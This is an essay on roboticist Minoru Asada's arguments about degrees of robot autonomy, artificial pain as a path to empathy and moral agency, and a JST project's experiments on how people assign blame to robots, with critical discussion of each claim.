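# Minoru Asada on the Autonomy, Agency and Responsibility of Robots

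## Asada's question and his case that autonomy comes in degrees

Minoru Asada is a roboticist at Osaka University who studies how minds develop. He helped found RoboCup, the international robot football competition, and has served as president of the Robotics Society of Japan. Since the late 2010s he has written on whether robots could ever be responsible for what they do. His position starts from the claim that humans and machines differ by degree in autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own behaviour. He thinks humans have less of it than they believe and machines can have some, whereas people usually suppose that humans have it and machines do not.

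Asada's field is cognitive developmental robotics, which studies how minds develop by means of robots that learn through a body and through contact with people. A psychologist studying how infants come to tell themselves apart from others will mostly observe infants, while a developmental roboticist proposes a mechanism, builds it into a robot and checks whether the ability appears. JST CRDS's *ロボティクスと社会* (2021) ("Robotics and Society"), an unsigned chapter in a survey by the strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), traces this method to the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people verify a truth by making something and not by observing it. The method helps explain Asada's argument, because he treats designing autonomous machines as a way to find out what human autonomy is.

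From October 2017 to March 2021 Asada led a JST project on whether AI systems and robots could become persons in law. Its setting was what the project called the Najimi society, from the Japanese for familiarity: a society in which people and robots have grown used to living together. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a legal scholar at Kyoto University, led the work on law. Asada explains the motive in the project's final report, *自律性の検討に基づくなじみ社会における人工知能の法的電子人格*. Lawyers had so far asked how developers and users can avoid harmful outcomes, and had made them pay or punished them when they failed. But nobody controls each step of a machine that revises its rules as it communicates with people, and some harm will happen whatever anyone does. If the law loads all of that harm onto developers, it may end up restricting development itself. The project therefore asked whether law could admit AI systems among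 its "legal beings", and on what conditions. (Its answer, for the present, was that it need not.)

JST's *Legal being*, the English outline of the project, compares such machines to a child trying to become independent of its parents. The machines may behave in ways their designer did not expect, so they appear to have a certain autonomy. The outline assumes three stages of machine autonomy, which should differ in how far a system can set its own objectives, how far it can rewrite its own programs, and how complex its calculations are. The project's working hypothesis was that responsibility comes in matching levels.

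Autonomy is only a first step toward moral or legal status. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and is accountable for it, while a moral patient is a being to which others can owe moral consideration. Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, and people who propose it for AI or robots call it electronic personhood. Something can have one of these statuses without having the others. A newborn is a moral patient and a legal person but not a moral agent. A company is a legal person, though it feels nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner that navigates a flat by itself has some autonomy in the engineering sense but none of these statuses.

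Asada published his argument about autonomy twice in 2020 under the English title *Rethinking Autonomy of Humans and Robots*, first as a six-page Japanese review in the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan and also as a thirteen-page English article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness. In the final report, he condenses the conclusions of both into three short paragraphs. The JST chapter, which cites the Japanese article, gives much of the same reasoning at greater length and adds the dispute with biology.

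### The view that only living things are autonomous

The opponents JST CRDS has in mind hold that only humans are autonomous. They argue that a person making a decision has some representation of herself as the one deciding, whereas a robot has no such representation and no conviction that it is the module where the decision happens. Their other argument is biological and draws on autopoiesis, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. A living cell, for example, takes in nutrients and turns them into the molecules it consists of, including those of the membrane that keeps the whole process together. According to Yamashita's *システム論的自我論*, an essay on Kant and autopoiesis, Maturana proposed the concept as a definition of life and first used the word in a 1972 Spanish paper.

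Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, applied the definition to present AI and argued that it is allopoietic, because it produces something other than itself and its outputs have to serve purposes that humans have set. Kawashima concluded that such systems do not meet the requirements for responsibility, and that the ethics of AI reduces to ethics among humans. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, systematically compared living and algorithmic systems and similarly concluded that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so.

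JST CRDS offers two answers. One is a computer simulation that Varela, Maturana and their colleague Uribe published in 1974. In the model, particles move on a grid. A catalyst turns raw material into links, which can join into chains or decay back into raw material. Occasionally a chain closes around the catalyst. Raw material can still pass through the chain but the catalyst cannot, so new links keep forming inside and can mend gaps in the chain. The simulated cell thus makes and repairs its own boundary, which the chapter presents as a demonstration of autopoiesis in a computer.

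It is unclear how much this proves. The model shows that one can write the organisation of a self-producing system as rules and run them on a machine, so the idea of autopoiesis does not by itself require living matter. But the computer running the model does not make its own circuits, and no one would call the computer autopoietic because the pattern on its grid is. The robots in dispute are not built on any such plan either. Kawashima could accept the simulation and still say that a care robot or a self-driving car produces none of its own parts.

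The other answer is to move from the single organism to social systems. The chapter argues that the strictly biological sense of autopoiesis then fades and a more essential sense remains, which machines might share. It connects this step with Varela's interest in the philosophers Michel Foucault and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and with the importance of interaction. Others have taken autopoiesis into the social sciences, most famously the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, but the extension is contested. According to *オートポイエーシス論*, a study of the theory held at Waseda University, those who applied it directly to social systems skipped steps in the argument. Tomczyk (2025) is more favourable, arguing in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that autopoiesis together with sensorimotor autonomy can establish autonomous agency for systems that are not themselves human, such as groups or a person coupled to a machine.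 Her systems all contain humans, however, so her argument gives much more support to calling a driver and car together an agent than to calling the car alone one.

Members of the biological school can also concede that people are far from self-governing in society. The chapter *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体* (2021), which works from the same theory as Kawashima, describes humans as both autonomous and governed from outside, yet still distinguishes living things from AI. So it is not enough for Asada to show that outside forces steer humans too. In his main argument, he attacks the idea that there is a purely self-governing self inside each person.

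### Free will as a story told afterwards

In the final report Asada calls free will a mere fantasy. In his view, various processes in the brain produce behaviour, and the conscious level then reconciles them into a coherent story. He considers this obvious from neuroscience. JST CRDS makes the same point more cautiously, saying that results suggest it, and adds in a footnote that many people who simply follow the manual also seem rather lacking in autonomy.

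A classic experiment illustrates the idea in both texts, though neither describes an experiment. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken claw to the left, which controls speech, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand, controlled by the right half, chose a shovel. When asked why, he said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half had not been shown the snow scene, and it produced a reason on the spot. This is good evidence that people can sincerely misreport why they acted. It is weaker evidence that they always do, since the patient's brain was unusual and pointing at a picture is very different from deciding to change jobs.

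According to Asada, the claim that only humans are truly autonomous assumes that humans have something pure, a conscious self from which decisions originate. He connects this idea with Kant's moral philosophy. He argues that neuroscientists have found no such origin, only processes and a later account of them. He concludes that humans lack pure autonomy too, so nobody can dismiss artificial systems for lacking "true" autonomy, and the difference between them and us is relative.

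### Two nervous systems

The final report also points out that the autonomic nervous system, despite its name, is not the system responsible for autonomy in the dictionary sense. It works without awareness, keeping the body's internal state steady (homeostasis), adjusting that state ahead of expected demands (allostasis) and helping to produce emotion. The cerebrospinal system, which consists of the brain and spinal cord, handles deliberate, reasoned action.

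Asada thinks a robot needs a counterpart to each. The designer can build in the autonomic part directly as reflexes, such as pulling the arm back from a hard knock or heading for the charger when the battery runs low. The deliberate part is harder because, he argues, conscious and logical thought requires the robot to have a concept of self. In his later work, he adds that the robot also needs something like the human experience of being the one who causes an action.

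He adds that the boundary between conscious and unconscious behaviour moves. When an adult learns to ride a bicycle, her autonomic system speeds up her heart and makes her sweat without any decision on her part. She has to think about everything else, including looking ahead, pedalling and steering towards the side she is falling to. A few weeks later she rides to work while planning her day. Her steering has become unconscious, so in Asada's scheme it now belongs with the autonomic system.

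This is anatomically loose, because the brain and spinal cord still control a practised cyclist's arms and legs, and the skill doesn't move into the nerves that control sweating. With practice, the skill needs less awareness. Read that way, the lesson for design is sensible. An engineer should not permanently fix which of a robot's actions are reflexes and which are deliberate, because a learner has to be able to turn deliberate actions into reflexes. A good design presumably also lets a reflex become deliberate again, as when a cyclist on an icy road starts thinking about her steering. Asada returned to the theme in August 2020 in a talk to the Robotics Society's committee on law and ethics. Inatani and Asada (2021) record in *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* that the talk ended with the layers of autonomy and how far designers can build them.

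### Whether the remaining difference matters

The weak point in Asada's argument is the step from "nobody has pure autonomy" to "the difference is relative". He is right that pure autonomy cannot separate humans from machines if nobody can have it. But the remaining differences can still be large enough to matter, just as a lorry can use a motorway but not a cliff, though neither is perfectly flat. A given machine might still be at the bottom of the scale.

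It is also unclear what the scale measures. A system can meet one of the project's criteria for its three stages without meeting another. A route planner, for example, performs enormous calculations but never sets its own destination. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that researchers rarely treat robot autonomy as more than a single scale from more human intervention to less. Even a gradual scale can have a threshold that matters, as when the law sets a minimum age for convicting children although they mature gradually.

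The argument also has consequences for human responsibility. Suppose that responsibility requires a conscious self that originates its decisions. If Asada is right that no one has such a self, then people aren't responsible either, and the driver is no more responsible than the car. Inatani accepts something close to this. JST CRDS reports his view that there is no point in pressing responsibility on users who, as far as neuroscience can tell, have no free will. He also told a conference session in October 2020 that a legal strategy of using free will to construct responsible subjects was in serious danger of early collapse. He sees this as a reason to redesign the law. But autonomy would then no longer be the reason we hold anyone responsible, so we would have no reason to hold a robot responsible just because it came to share the reduced autonomy that humans turn out to have.

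Suppose instead that responsibility never needed such an origin. The cyclist who hits a pedestrian while planning her day did not consciously choose that turn of the handlebars, but we blame her because she could have paid attention and knew that she should. On this view the neuroscience is less of a threat to human responsibility, but it also gives no reason to hold robots responsible. That depends on which capacities responsibility requires and whether robots have them. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires and to endorse or change them. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) draws on the Kantian tradition, in which ethics constrains an autonomous agent from within. Capacities like these may well come in degrees. That would give Asada a better argument for his conclusion, without the claim that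 free will is a fantasy, though he would then have to show that robots have some of these capacities.

Some of the disagreement is about the word itself. Haselager (2007), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, observed that roboticists use "autonomy" to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. A warehouse robot that works all night without supervision has plenty of autonomy in the first sense and perhaps none in the second, so the two groups cannot argue straightforwardly about whether it is autonomous. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguished a descriptive use of the word for machines from a normative use for humans. Asada's comparison is open to this criticism because the growing independence of machines is autonomy in the engineer's sense, while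 the responsibility he hopes to reach depends on autonomy in the philosopher's sense. Haselager also proposed bringing the two groups together by asking what makes a goal genuinely one's own. His answer was the body and the constant self-regulation that keeps it stable. This fits Asada's work fairly well, since his designs start from bodily regulation and, in his later proposals, from artificial pain.

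In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot may not be responsible even if it has consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, because it also matters how an agent acquired its capacities. Better engineering does not obviously remove this objection. Critics of robot responsibility more usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that the next generation will have it.

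They take the point from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagined two academics. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, equally talented, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants another Ann, so he has brainwashers replace Beth's values with Ann's without Beth knowing. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her life whenever she reflects on it. The two are now alike in every relevant respect, yet Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as on its current internal state.

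On this account, a robot is in Beth's position from the start. Learning does not change this, because a robot needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function that scores outcomes. Engineers supply this function, and the robot cannot get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge the objection that genes and upbringing program humans too. They reply that only some kinds of outside causes, including manipulation, destroy autonomy.

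This argument is serious but has a weakness. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent, so it is hard to see why hunger and the fear of pain do not count, since we evolved them without any say and few of us can shed them. If they do count, human autonomy is compromised too, and the difference between humans and robots is again relative, as Asada holds. If they do not, it must be because people can build a life on top of their drives and sometimes reject what they were taught, like the mercenary in Hakli and Mäkelä's own example who becomes a peace activist. A robot that could revise its own goals, one of the criteria in Asada's project, would be a step closer to this. It would still revise them by standards that began with its engineers. The main disagreement between Asada and Hakli and Mäkelä is how much that counts against the robot, given that a child's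 standards begin with its parents.

Asada's general reply to those who deny machine autonomy is that it is easy to rule machines out by applying the biological definition strictly, but that doing so ends thinking and productive discussion. He would rather try to design machine autonomy and use the attempt to re-examine the biological kind. His complaint fits some of his opponents, such as Rafael Capurro, who declares in *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* that a robot is a "what" and never a "who", and that talk of robots as moral agents addresses an imaginary problem. *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, also objects to the either-or question of whether machines are autonomous, holding that it draws attention away from how these systems change human relations.

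But a denial can be true even if it is unproductive, and some of the denials are productive. Kawashima's leads him to ask what society should do if too many people pour affection into machines. Hakli and Mäkelä, in theirs, specify that a responsible robot would need values that were its own because of how it had come to hold them. This requirement concerns development, which is Asada's own subject.

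## What a robot would need to become a moral agent

Asada thinks a robot needs a concept of self before it can act deliberately, and part of having a self is being able to tell what one has done from what has happened. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing an action and its effects. This sense matters for responsibility because a person who could never tell her own actions from someone else's could hardly be held responsible for knocking over a lamp.

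The comparator model, which began as a theory of how people control their movements, explains this sense through prediction. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, uses it to predict what the movement will feel, look and sound like, and compares the prediction with what the person actually senses. People feel that the movement is their own doing when the two match closely, and someone else's when they don't. This is the usual explanation of why people can hardly tickle themselves. A robot can run the same check. If somebody hits its forearm with a hammer while it is reaching for a cup, it can register the blow as coming from outside, because it predicted only the light pressure of the cup. If it had rapped on the table itself, it would have predicted the jolt.

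In *Synthetic agency*, Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019) argue that the comparator model is incomplete. It cannot explain why some amputees feel that they are moving a limb they no longer have. People also infer afterwards whether they caused something. Suppose a boy fires a toy gun and misses, but the target falls anyway. He will doubt that he knocked it down if other children were shooting too, but if he was alone, he will conclude that he did and feel accordingly. Psychologists therefore distinguish a feeling of agency, which is quick and wordless, from a judgment of agency, which draws on beliefs and circumstances. On one account, the brain weighs all these cues by their reliability.

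Roboticists have already used the comparator. Some robots learn to predict their own motor noise from their joint movements, and a sound that does not match the prediction produces a larger error. Legaspi and colleagues want to add the later inference. A machine would estimate its confidence that its action caused the outcome and its confidence that the two were unrelated, and would credit itself with the outcome if the first was higher. It would also need counterfactual reasoning to work out whether the target would have fallen if nobody had fired.

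They would also measure how smoothly the robot chose its action, since people feel more agency over actions they chose freely and without inner conflict. One possible measure is the entropy of the choice, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the robot gives to each action. A robot split evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit. One that favours an action by 99 to 1 has chosen far more smoothly, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

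All of this produces numbers, but Legaspi and colleagues define the sense of agency as a subjective experience. A robot might correctly record which breakages it had caused without experiencing anything. That record would help an accident investigator, but it would not show that the robot felt like the author of its actions. The first step of Asada's own proposal has a similar gap.

### Building in pain

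Asada, in *Artificial Pain* (2018), proposed that a conscious robot mind could develop out of pain. He set out six steps:

1. Engineers build a pain system into the robot.
2. A mirror neuron system lets it feel pain in others.
3. Empathy develops in stages.
4. A first form of morality emerges.
5. The robot becomes a moral agent and also an object of moral consideration.
6. People debate its legal status.

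Asada started from pain partly because he thought the deep learning of the time mostly linked sensory data to labels, with little connection to movement. It therefore lacked the body and the social contact that he thought minds need to develop.

The human pain system carries two kinds of information. Information about where the pain is, how strong it is and what it feels like goes to the part of the cortex that handles touch. Information about how unpleasant it is and the urge to act goes to regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. Ordinary touch can also weaken the pain signal in the spinal cord, which is why people rub a bruise. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed this mechanism in their gate theory in 1965.

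Asada copies this arrangement in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019). When the hammer hits the robot, its harm signal should go to one part that locates the blow and another that sets an emotional state. The robot stores the sight of the hammer along with that state. It then learns by trial and error that pulling away or rubbing the spot reduces the signal.

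Asada's group has built a sensor for this, a soft cylinder of silicone rubber containing a disc filled with iron particles, above four flat coils. Pressing on the rubber shifts the disc, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to calculate the force in three directions. Asada compared a rubbing finger with a hammer blow, and the hammer produced a visibly sharper waveform. This is decent evidence that a robot can tell the two apart, though the test covered only one finger and one hammer. Sharpness is also an unreliable sign of harm, since a closing door can crush an arm slowly, while a friendly slap on the back is sudden and harmless. A designer still has to decide which signals count as damage.

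According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain*, Asada reported in February 2020 that his group had connected such sensors to Affetto, a robot built to look like a child's head, which could then signal emotions. Other groups have worked on learning. Feng and Zeng hit the arm of a small humanoid robot with a black object while a camera recorded it, and the robot learned to avoid the object on sight.

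Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, discusses Asada's sensor and Affetto, and objects that such systems have at most nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. Humans can also have either one without the other. Soldiers may not notice a wound until the battle is over, and amputees can feel pain in a missing leg.

Sharkey would rather use biologists' tests for pain in animals. In one set of experiments, Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected three groups of trout with bee venom, vinegar or harmless salt water, and handled a fourth without injecting it. The fish given venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress, but stopped doing so when given morphine. Other signs include guarding a wound, accepting some harm to get something the animal wants, and working to obtain a painkiller. Sharkey finds that robots meet few of these criteria.

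An engineer could build a robot to meet more of these criteria. Asada's design already includes a way to turn the harm signal down, so an engineer could check whether the robot will give up battery charge to have its arm rubbed. But the result would mean less than it does for trout, which nobody designed to pass the test, because the engineer knows the criteria and can program the behaviour directly. Sharkey cites a similar point from the philosopher Jilles Smids, who says that if a robot dog yelps when kicked, the most likely explanation is that someone designed it to yelp.

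Sharkey also argues that future robots are unlikely to feel pain, because they have no living, self-producing body. That argument depends on the biological view of autonomy that Asada rejects, so it will not persuade him. Her point about present robots seems right and does not depend on that view.

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggested that a harm signal becomes suffering when the negative state becomes part of the system's model of itself, so that the system consciously represents its own preferences as frustrated and wants the state to end. If he is right, the order of Asada's steps is awkward, because his robot is supposed to feel pain at the first step but gets a concept of self only later, by learning to tell itself from others. Asada could reply that infants also acquire a self gradually, and that the harm signal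 turns into pain as the self develops. But then felt pain would result from the development and could not start it.

### Seeing someone else struck

Asada wants a robot to develop a mirror neuron system like the one he assumes lets people perceive each other's pain. Mirror neurons are nerve cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Researchers in Parma discovered them in macaques in the 1990s, and scientists still dispute how much of human empathy they explain.

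Asada worked with Yukie Nagai and Yuji Kawai on a model of how a robot could come to connect other people's movements with its own. In their model, a young infant sees too poorly to tell its own moving hand from its mother's, so it links its motor commands to the sight of both. These links remain as its vision sharpens, so seeing the mother's hand move still activates the infant's own command for that movement. A robot that starts with blurred vision can acquire the same links.

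This model covers actions, and Asada says mirroring "could be expanded" to emotions. Among the other models he cites from his group, one simulates an infant that starts with only pleasure and displeasure and, through contact with a caregiver, comes to distinguish happiness, surprise and anger. Another estimates a person's emotional state and produces its own emotional expressions. These models cover parts of the second step, but he describes none of them as dealing with pain.

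The best support for his design comes from a 2004 study in which Tania Singer and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone they loved was in pain. The parts of the pain network that handle the unpleasantness of pain became active, but the parts that locate it did not. In Asada's 2019 design, when the robot later sees a hammer land on a woman's forearm, its own sensors register nothing, but the sight calls up the stored memory of the blow to its own arm and the bad emotional state that went with it. The robot uses that state to estimate hers.

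Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence for the first two steps, and that both are hypotheses that presume reductionism. This is too harsh if the steps are about detecting and reacting, because the sensor works and the models of mirroring and shared emotion cover parts of the second step. But Asada wrote that the robot would feel pain and might feel it in others, and Yue is right that Asada offers no evidence for that.

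A robot that understands other people's injuries by recalling its own will understand only the injuries it can have. If its skin does not register heat, it has nothing to recall when it sees a man scald his hand. It could learn about burns from descriptions or from watching faces, but then it would rely less on its own pain to understand other people's. People with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder, never feel physical pain, yet we still hold them morally responsible. So pain may be one route to moral agency, but it does not seem necessary.

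### From empathy to morality

Asada distinguishes several kinds of empathy and matches them to how well the robot can tell itself from others. The simplest is emotional contagion, where one individual catches another's state. A robot at this stage might see the woman struck and pull back its own arm. For emotional empathy it also needs self-awareness, so that it can share her state without confusing it with its own. A robot that could not tell itself from her might respond to her injury by rubbing its own forearm. Cognitive empathy means working out what she feels and why. With sympathy or compassion, the robot would be concerned for her even if its own state did not match hers.

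The last of Asada's seven stages of self and other is control over emotions towards one's own group and outsiders. Empathy and morality are different. Many people feel deeply for their family but very little for strangers. Similarly, a robot whose empathy was working normally might help only its owner when the owner and a burglar had both been hit.

The robot's behaviour becomes moral when it recalls what lowered its own signal and does something similar for the woman, perhaps rubbing her arm. In the 2018 paper, Asada writes that a robot that successfully generates such behaviour could be a moral agent. He adds that this could be a solution to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

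He also concedes in the same paper that the model of moral behaviour is for now a "story of fantasy". He says engineers still have to connect the locating and emotional sides of pain, have the robot recall its own experience when it sees someone hurt, and generate a suitable response. These unfinished steps make up most of the example. So far he has a working sensor, models of parts of the intermediate steps, and a diagram of the rest.

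Even if engineers completed everything on the list, relieving pain would be a poor criterion for moral agency. Dentists hurt patients for their own good, and a robot that stopped the drilling would interfere with the treatment. A gas leak can kill a sleeping family without causing any pain, so a robot would need much more than sensitivity to pain to follow Asimov's law. A moral agent has to judge when pain matters and be accountable for that judgment.

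By the project's final report in 2021, Asada had moved some way towards this view. He still says that learning to prevent others' pain can count as early moral behaviour. But to be a moral agent in a more general and explicit sense, the robot must also be able to put the whole process into language, which should help it extend what it has learned to new cases. He adds that deciding when to step in depends on many factors and is difficult for humans too. The language requirement is an improvement, because a robot that can explain why it held back at the dentist's has begun to answer for its conduct. However, a good explanation would not prove that the robot had acted for that reason, any more than it does with people.

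### Whether a moral agent is also a moral patient

In the 2018 paper, Asada says that a robot that relieves others' pain could be a moral agent and "at the same time" may have a right to moral treatment, which would make it a moral patient. In the final report, he separates the two. He now treats the question of whether robots can be owed moral treatment as a higher hurdle, one that human society needs to discuss broadly and deeply.

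The later view is better, because being a moral agent does not imply being a moral patient. We can wrong a being for its own sake only if something matters to it. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) develops a position he calls realist, which closely ties being a moral patient to the ability to experience conscious satisfaction or suffering. Helping others is a different ability. If the robot comforts the woman without feeling anything, we may have reason to be glad of it and to keep it in good repair, but we do not wrong it by hitting it with the hammer again.

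If the robot does feel pain, it became a moral patient at the first step, when the hammer hit it, before it had helped anybody. We do not think a baby has to comfort someone before it is wrong to hurt it. So on the realist view, Asada is wrong to base the robot's claim to moral treatment on its good deeds, because the robot has that claim from the first step if it feels pain and never gains it if it doesn't.

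The philosopher John Danaher holds that if a robot behaves roughly like a being we already recognise as having moral status, we should recognise the robot too, whatever is going on inside it. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that moral status depends on our relationships with robots and not on their properties. Either view would help Asada reach his fifth step but make his first unnecessary, because a robot that winced and comforted people convincingly would qualify without a pain system. People may already tend to react this way, since participants in one of the project's experiments held a robot more responsible the more they thought it could feel.

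Another philosopher, Jeff Sebo, suggests acting under uncertainty by multiplying the chance that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Someone who gave the struck robot a one per cent chance of feeling would then owe it a hundredth of the concern owed to a being that certainly felt the same. Sharkey worries that this kind of generosity could lead people to direct their care to machines that do not need it, or to trust robots to look after children and the elderly because they think the robots care back. These risks are good reasons to be careful about what we tell people about robots, but they aren't evidence about whether the robot feels.

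If Asada's plan worked, it would create a being that can suffer in order to get one that behaves well, which also raises the question of whether anyone should carry it out. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, sees no reason to make a robot suffer, even to help it report damage. Kuehn and Haddadin had already given a robot arm a pain reflex to make it safer around people, and the arm doesn't need to feel anything for that purpose. Asada would have to reply that empathy requires the feeling of pain, which is the part of his hypothesis with the least evidence.

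### What Asada now claims

In the final report, Asada writes that engineers have achieved autonomy, empathy and the learning of moral behaviour separately and with limitations, but that joining them will take further breakthroughs in the design of bodies and brains. Nobody had yet tested whether the overall model works. His group had partly built the sensor and the pain-processing system, and hoped to combine them in a prototype.

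He has kept the hypothesis since then but states it more carefully. In the abstract of a November 2023 talk at the University of Maryland, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*, the first step is to embed a touch and pain nervous system, and he no longer adds that the robot will feel pain. In the second step, he now asks whether robots can use this system to "understand" touch and pain in others, where in 2018 he had written "feel". He also asks whether empathy and early morality can emerge, and whether robots could be moral beings. He notes that the numbering shows "the order of my confidence". These changes partly meet Yue's objection by claiming less, but they add no evidence. Asada and Kawai's *Toward Socially Aware Robots: Pain, Embodiment, and Governance* (2026) continues the programme.

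Legal status comes last in the 2023 list, as it did in 2018, but the project took up legal questions without waiting for the earlier steps. Asada explains in the final report that there were hardly any real cases of robots with an ethical sense, so it was more productive to discuss how the law should treat the kinds of machines that already exist.

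## Whom people hold responsible when a robot fails

People may blame a robot for a failure whether or not it is a moral agent. Asada's project used a laboratory game and a survey about filmed accidents to study how people assign this blame. His Osaka colleague Yuji Kawai led both studies. Asada presents the game's results as support for the project's hypothesis that levels of responsibility match levels of autonomy.

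### A game that almost everyone had to lose

Kawai, Miyake, Park and colleagues (2023) report the game in full in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*. Asada supervised the work. Forty-eight Japanese participants in their twenties each played against a 25-year-old woman, a small robot named Sota and a computer with a webcam, in random order. In each of ten rounds, player and partner chose at the same time between "I want more" and "I will give it over to my partner". If only one demanded more, that one got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both demanded more, each lost 10 yen, and if both yielded, neither got anything.

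The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. They also said that the robot and the computer used artificial intelligence that could read the player's face, but every partner demanded in six rounds and yielded in four, in random order, whatever the player did. The woman was an experimenter posing as another participant. The team excluded data from two further recruits who saw through this.

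A player who always demanded more therefore earned 4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen, and one who always yielded earned 6 × 20 = 120 yen. For a player who could not predict the partner's choices, always demanding more was the best strategy on average. To pass 500 yen, a player had to guess the partner's choice correctly in all ten rounds, which would have paid 520 yen. With one wrong guess, a player could earn at most 490 yen.

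After each game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they and their partner had each caused the shortfall, and how far each was responsible for it. The average ratings were:

| | Woman | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner caused it | 4.08 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Participant caused it | 4.13 | 4.67 | 4.35 |
| Partner was responsible | 3.42 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| Participant was responsible | 4.17 | 4.33 | 3.88 |

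The responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between partners. The clearest difference was in how much participants saw each partner as a cause, compared with themselves. By this measure, they rated the robot lower than the woman. They also held themselves more responsible than any of their partners. This may be partly cultural, since Kawai and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people tended to attribute failures to themselves.

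### How clever and how sensitive the partner seems

Participants also rated 18 mental abilities of each partner before and after playing. The ratings fell into two groups. Perceived Agency is how far people think something can plan and act, and covers abilities such as planning, thought, memory and self-control. It is a judgment about someone else, unlike the sense of agency. Perceived Experience is how far people think something can sense and feel, and covers pain, fear, hunger and joy. The woman scored highest on Experience, but the robot outscored her on Agency.

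Morality fell into the Experience group, whereas Gray and colleagues, who devised the scale, had found it in the Agency group. This fits Asada's view that morality develops out of pain and empathy. But it is evidence only that these participants associated morality with feeling, which other people apparently do not.

The researchers then subtracted each participant's rating of themselves from their rating of the partner, and compared the difference with the scores for Agency and Experience after the game. Participants who gave the robot a higher Agency score saw it as less of a cause (r = −0.40) and held it less responsible (r = −0.43). Those who gave it a higher Experience score held it more responsible (r = 0.34). These correlations are moderate, with Agency accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in responsibility and Experience for about 12 per cent. The amount of money participants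 had earned made no detectable difference.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants expected a clever robot to play well, and so concluded that the mistake was their own. A robot with feelings might seem to have acted selfishly on purpose, or make people uneasy.

The influence may instead have run the other way, with participants deciding that the robot had let them down and then rating it as less clever. Consistent with this, the scores from before the game did not correlate significantly with cause or responsibility for any partner. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which perceptions of mind lead to judgments of responsibility, but they assumed that direction and then removed paths to improve the fit. Subtracting one rating from the other is also a problem, because a lower result could mean that a participant blamed the robot less or blamed herself more.

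For the computer, no such correlation was significant. In the project's annual report for fiscal 2019, the team concludes from the differences between partners that the process is specific to robots. That conclusion is too strong, because the computer's correlations with responsibility had the same signs as the robot's, at −0.23 for Agency and 0.28 for Experience. With 48 participants, a correlation of 0.34 is significant and one of 0.28 is not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In an earlier run of the game, the same team had found that higher Agency went with less causal blame for all three partners. People may be slower to suspect any partner that seems capable.

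### Whether more autonomy brings more responsibility

In the project's final report of 2021, Asada writes that the game supports the hypothesis of matching levels of autonomy and responsibility, apparently without a further experiment to rely on. Miyake, Kawai and colleagues had already reported in *Relationship between mind perception and responsibility in a collaborative task* (2018) that participants held partners less responsible if they rated them higher on abilities that mattered for the task, such as thought. A 2019 conference paper examined cause but not responsibility. The annual report for fiscal 2019 gives a more detailed result for the robot, that Agency lowered causal blame and Experience raised responsibility, and mentions that the team had submitted an article about it to an international journal. Asada repeats that result in the final report. Neither report gives a sample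 size or coefficients, but both very probably describe the data that the team published in 2023.

Those data are poor support for the hypothesis. Every participant met the same robot, which made the same number of random demands. Only people's opinions of the robot varied, so the game did not compare different levels of autonomy. Perceived Agency is also a doubtful measure of autonomy, because it mostly concerns intelligence and includes no question about whether the robot sets its own goals. Most importantly, participants who thought the robot more capable tended to hold it less responsible, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

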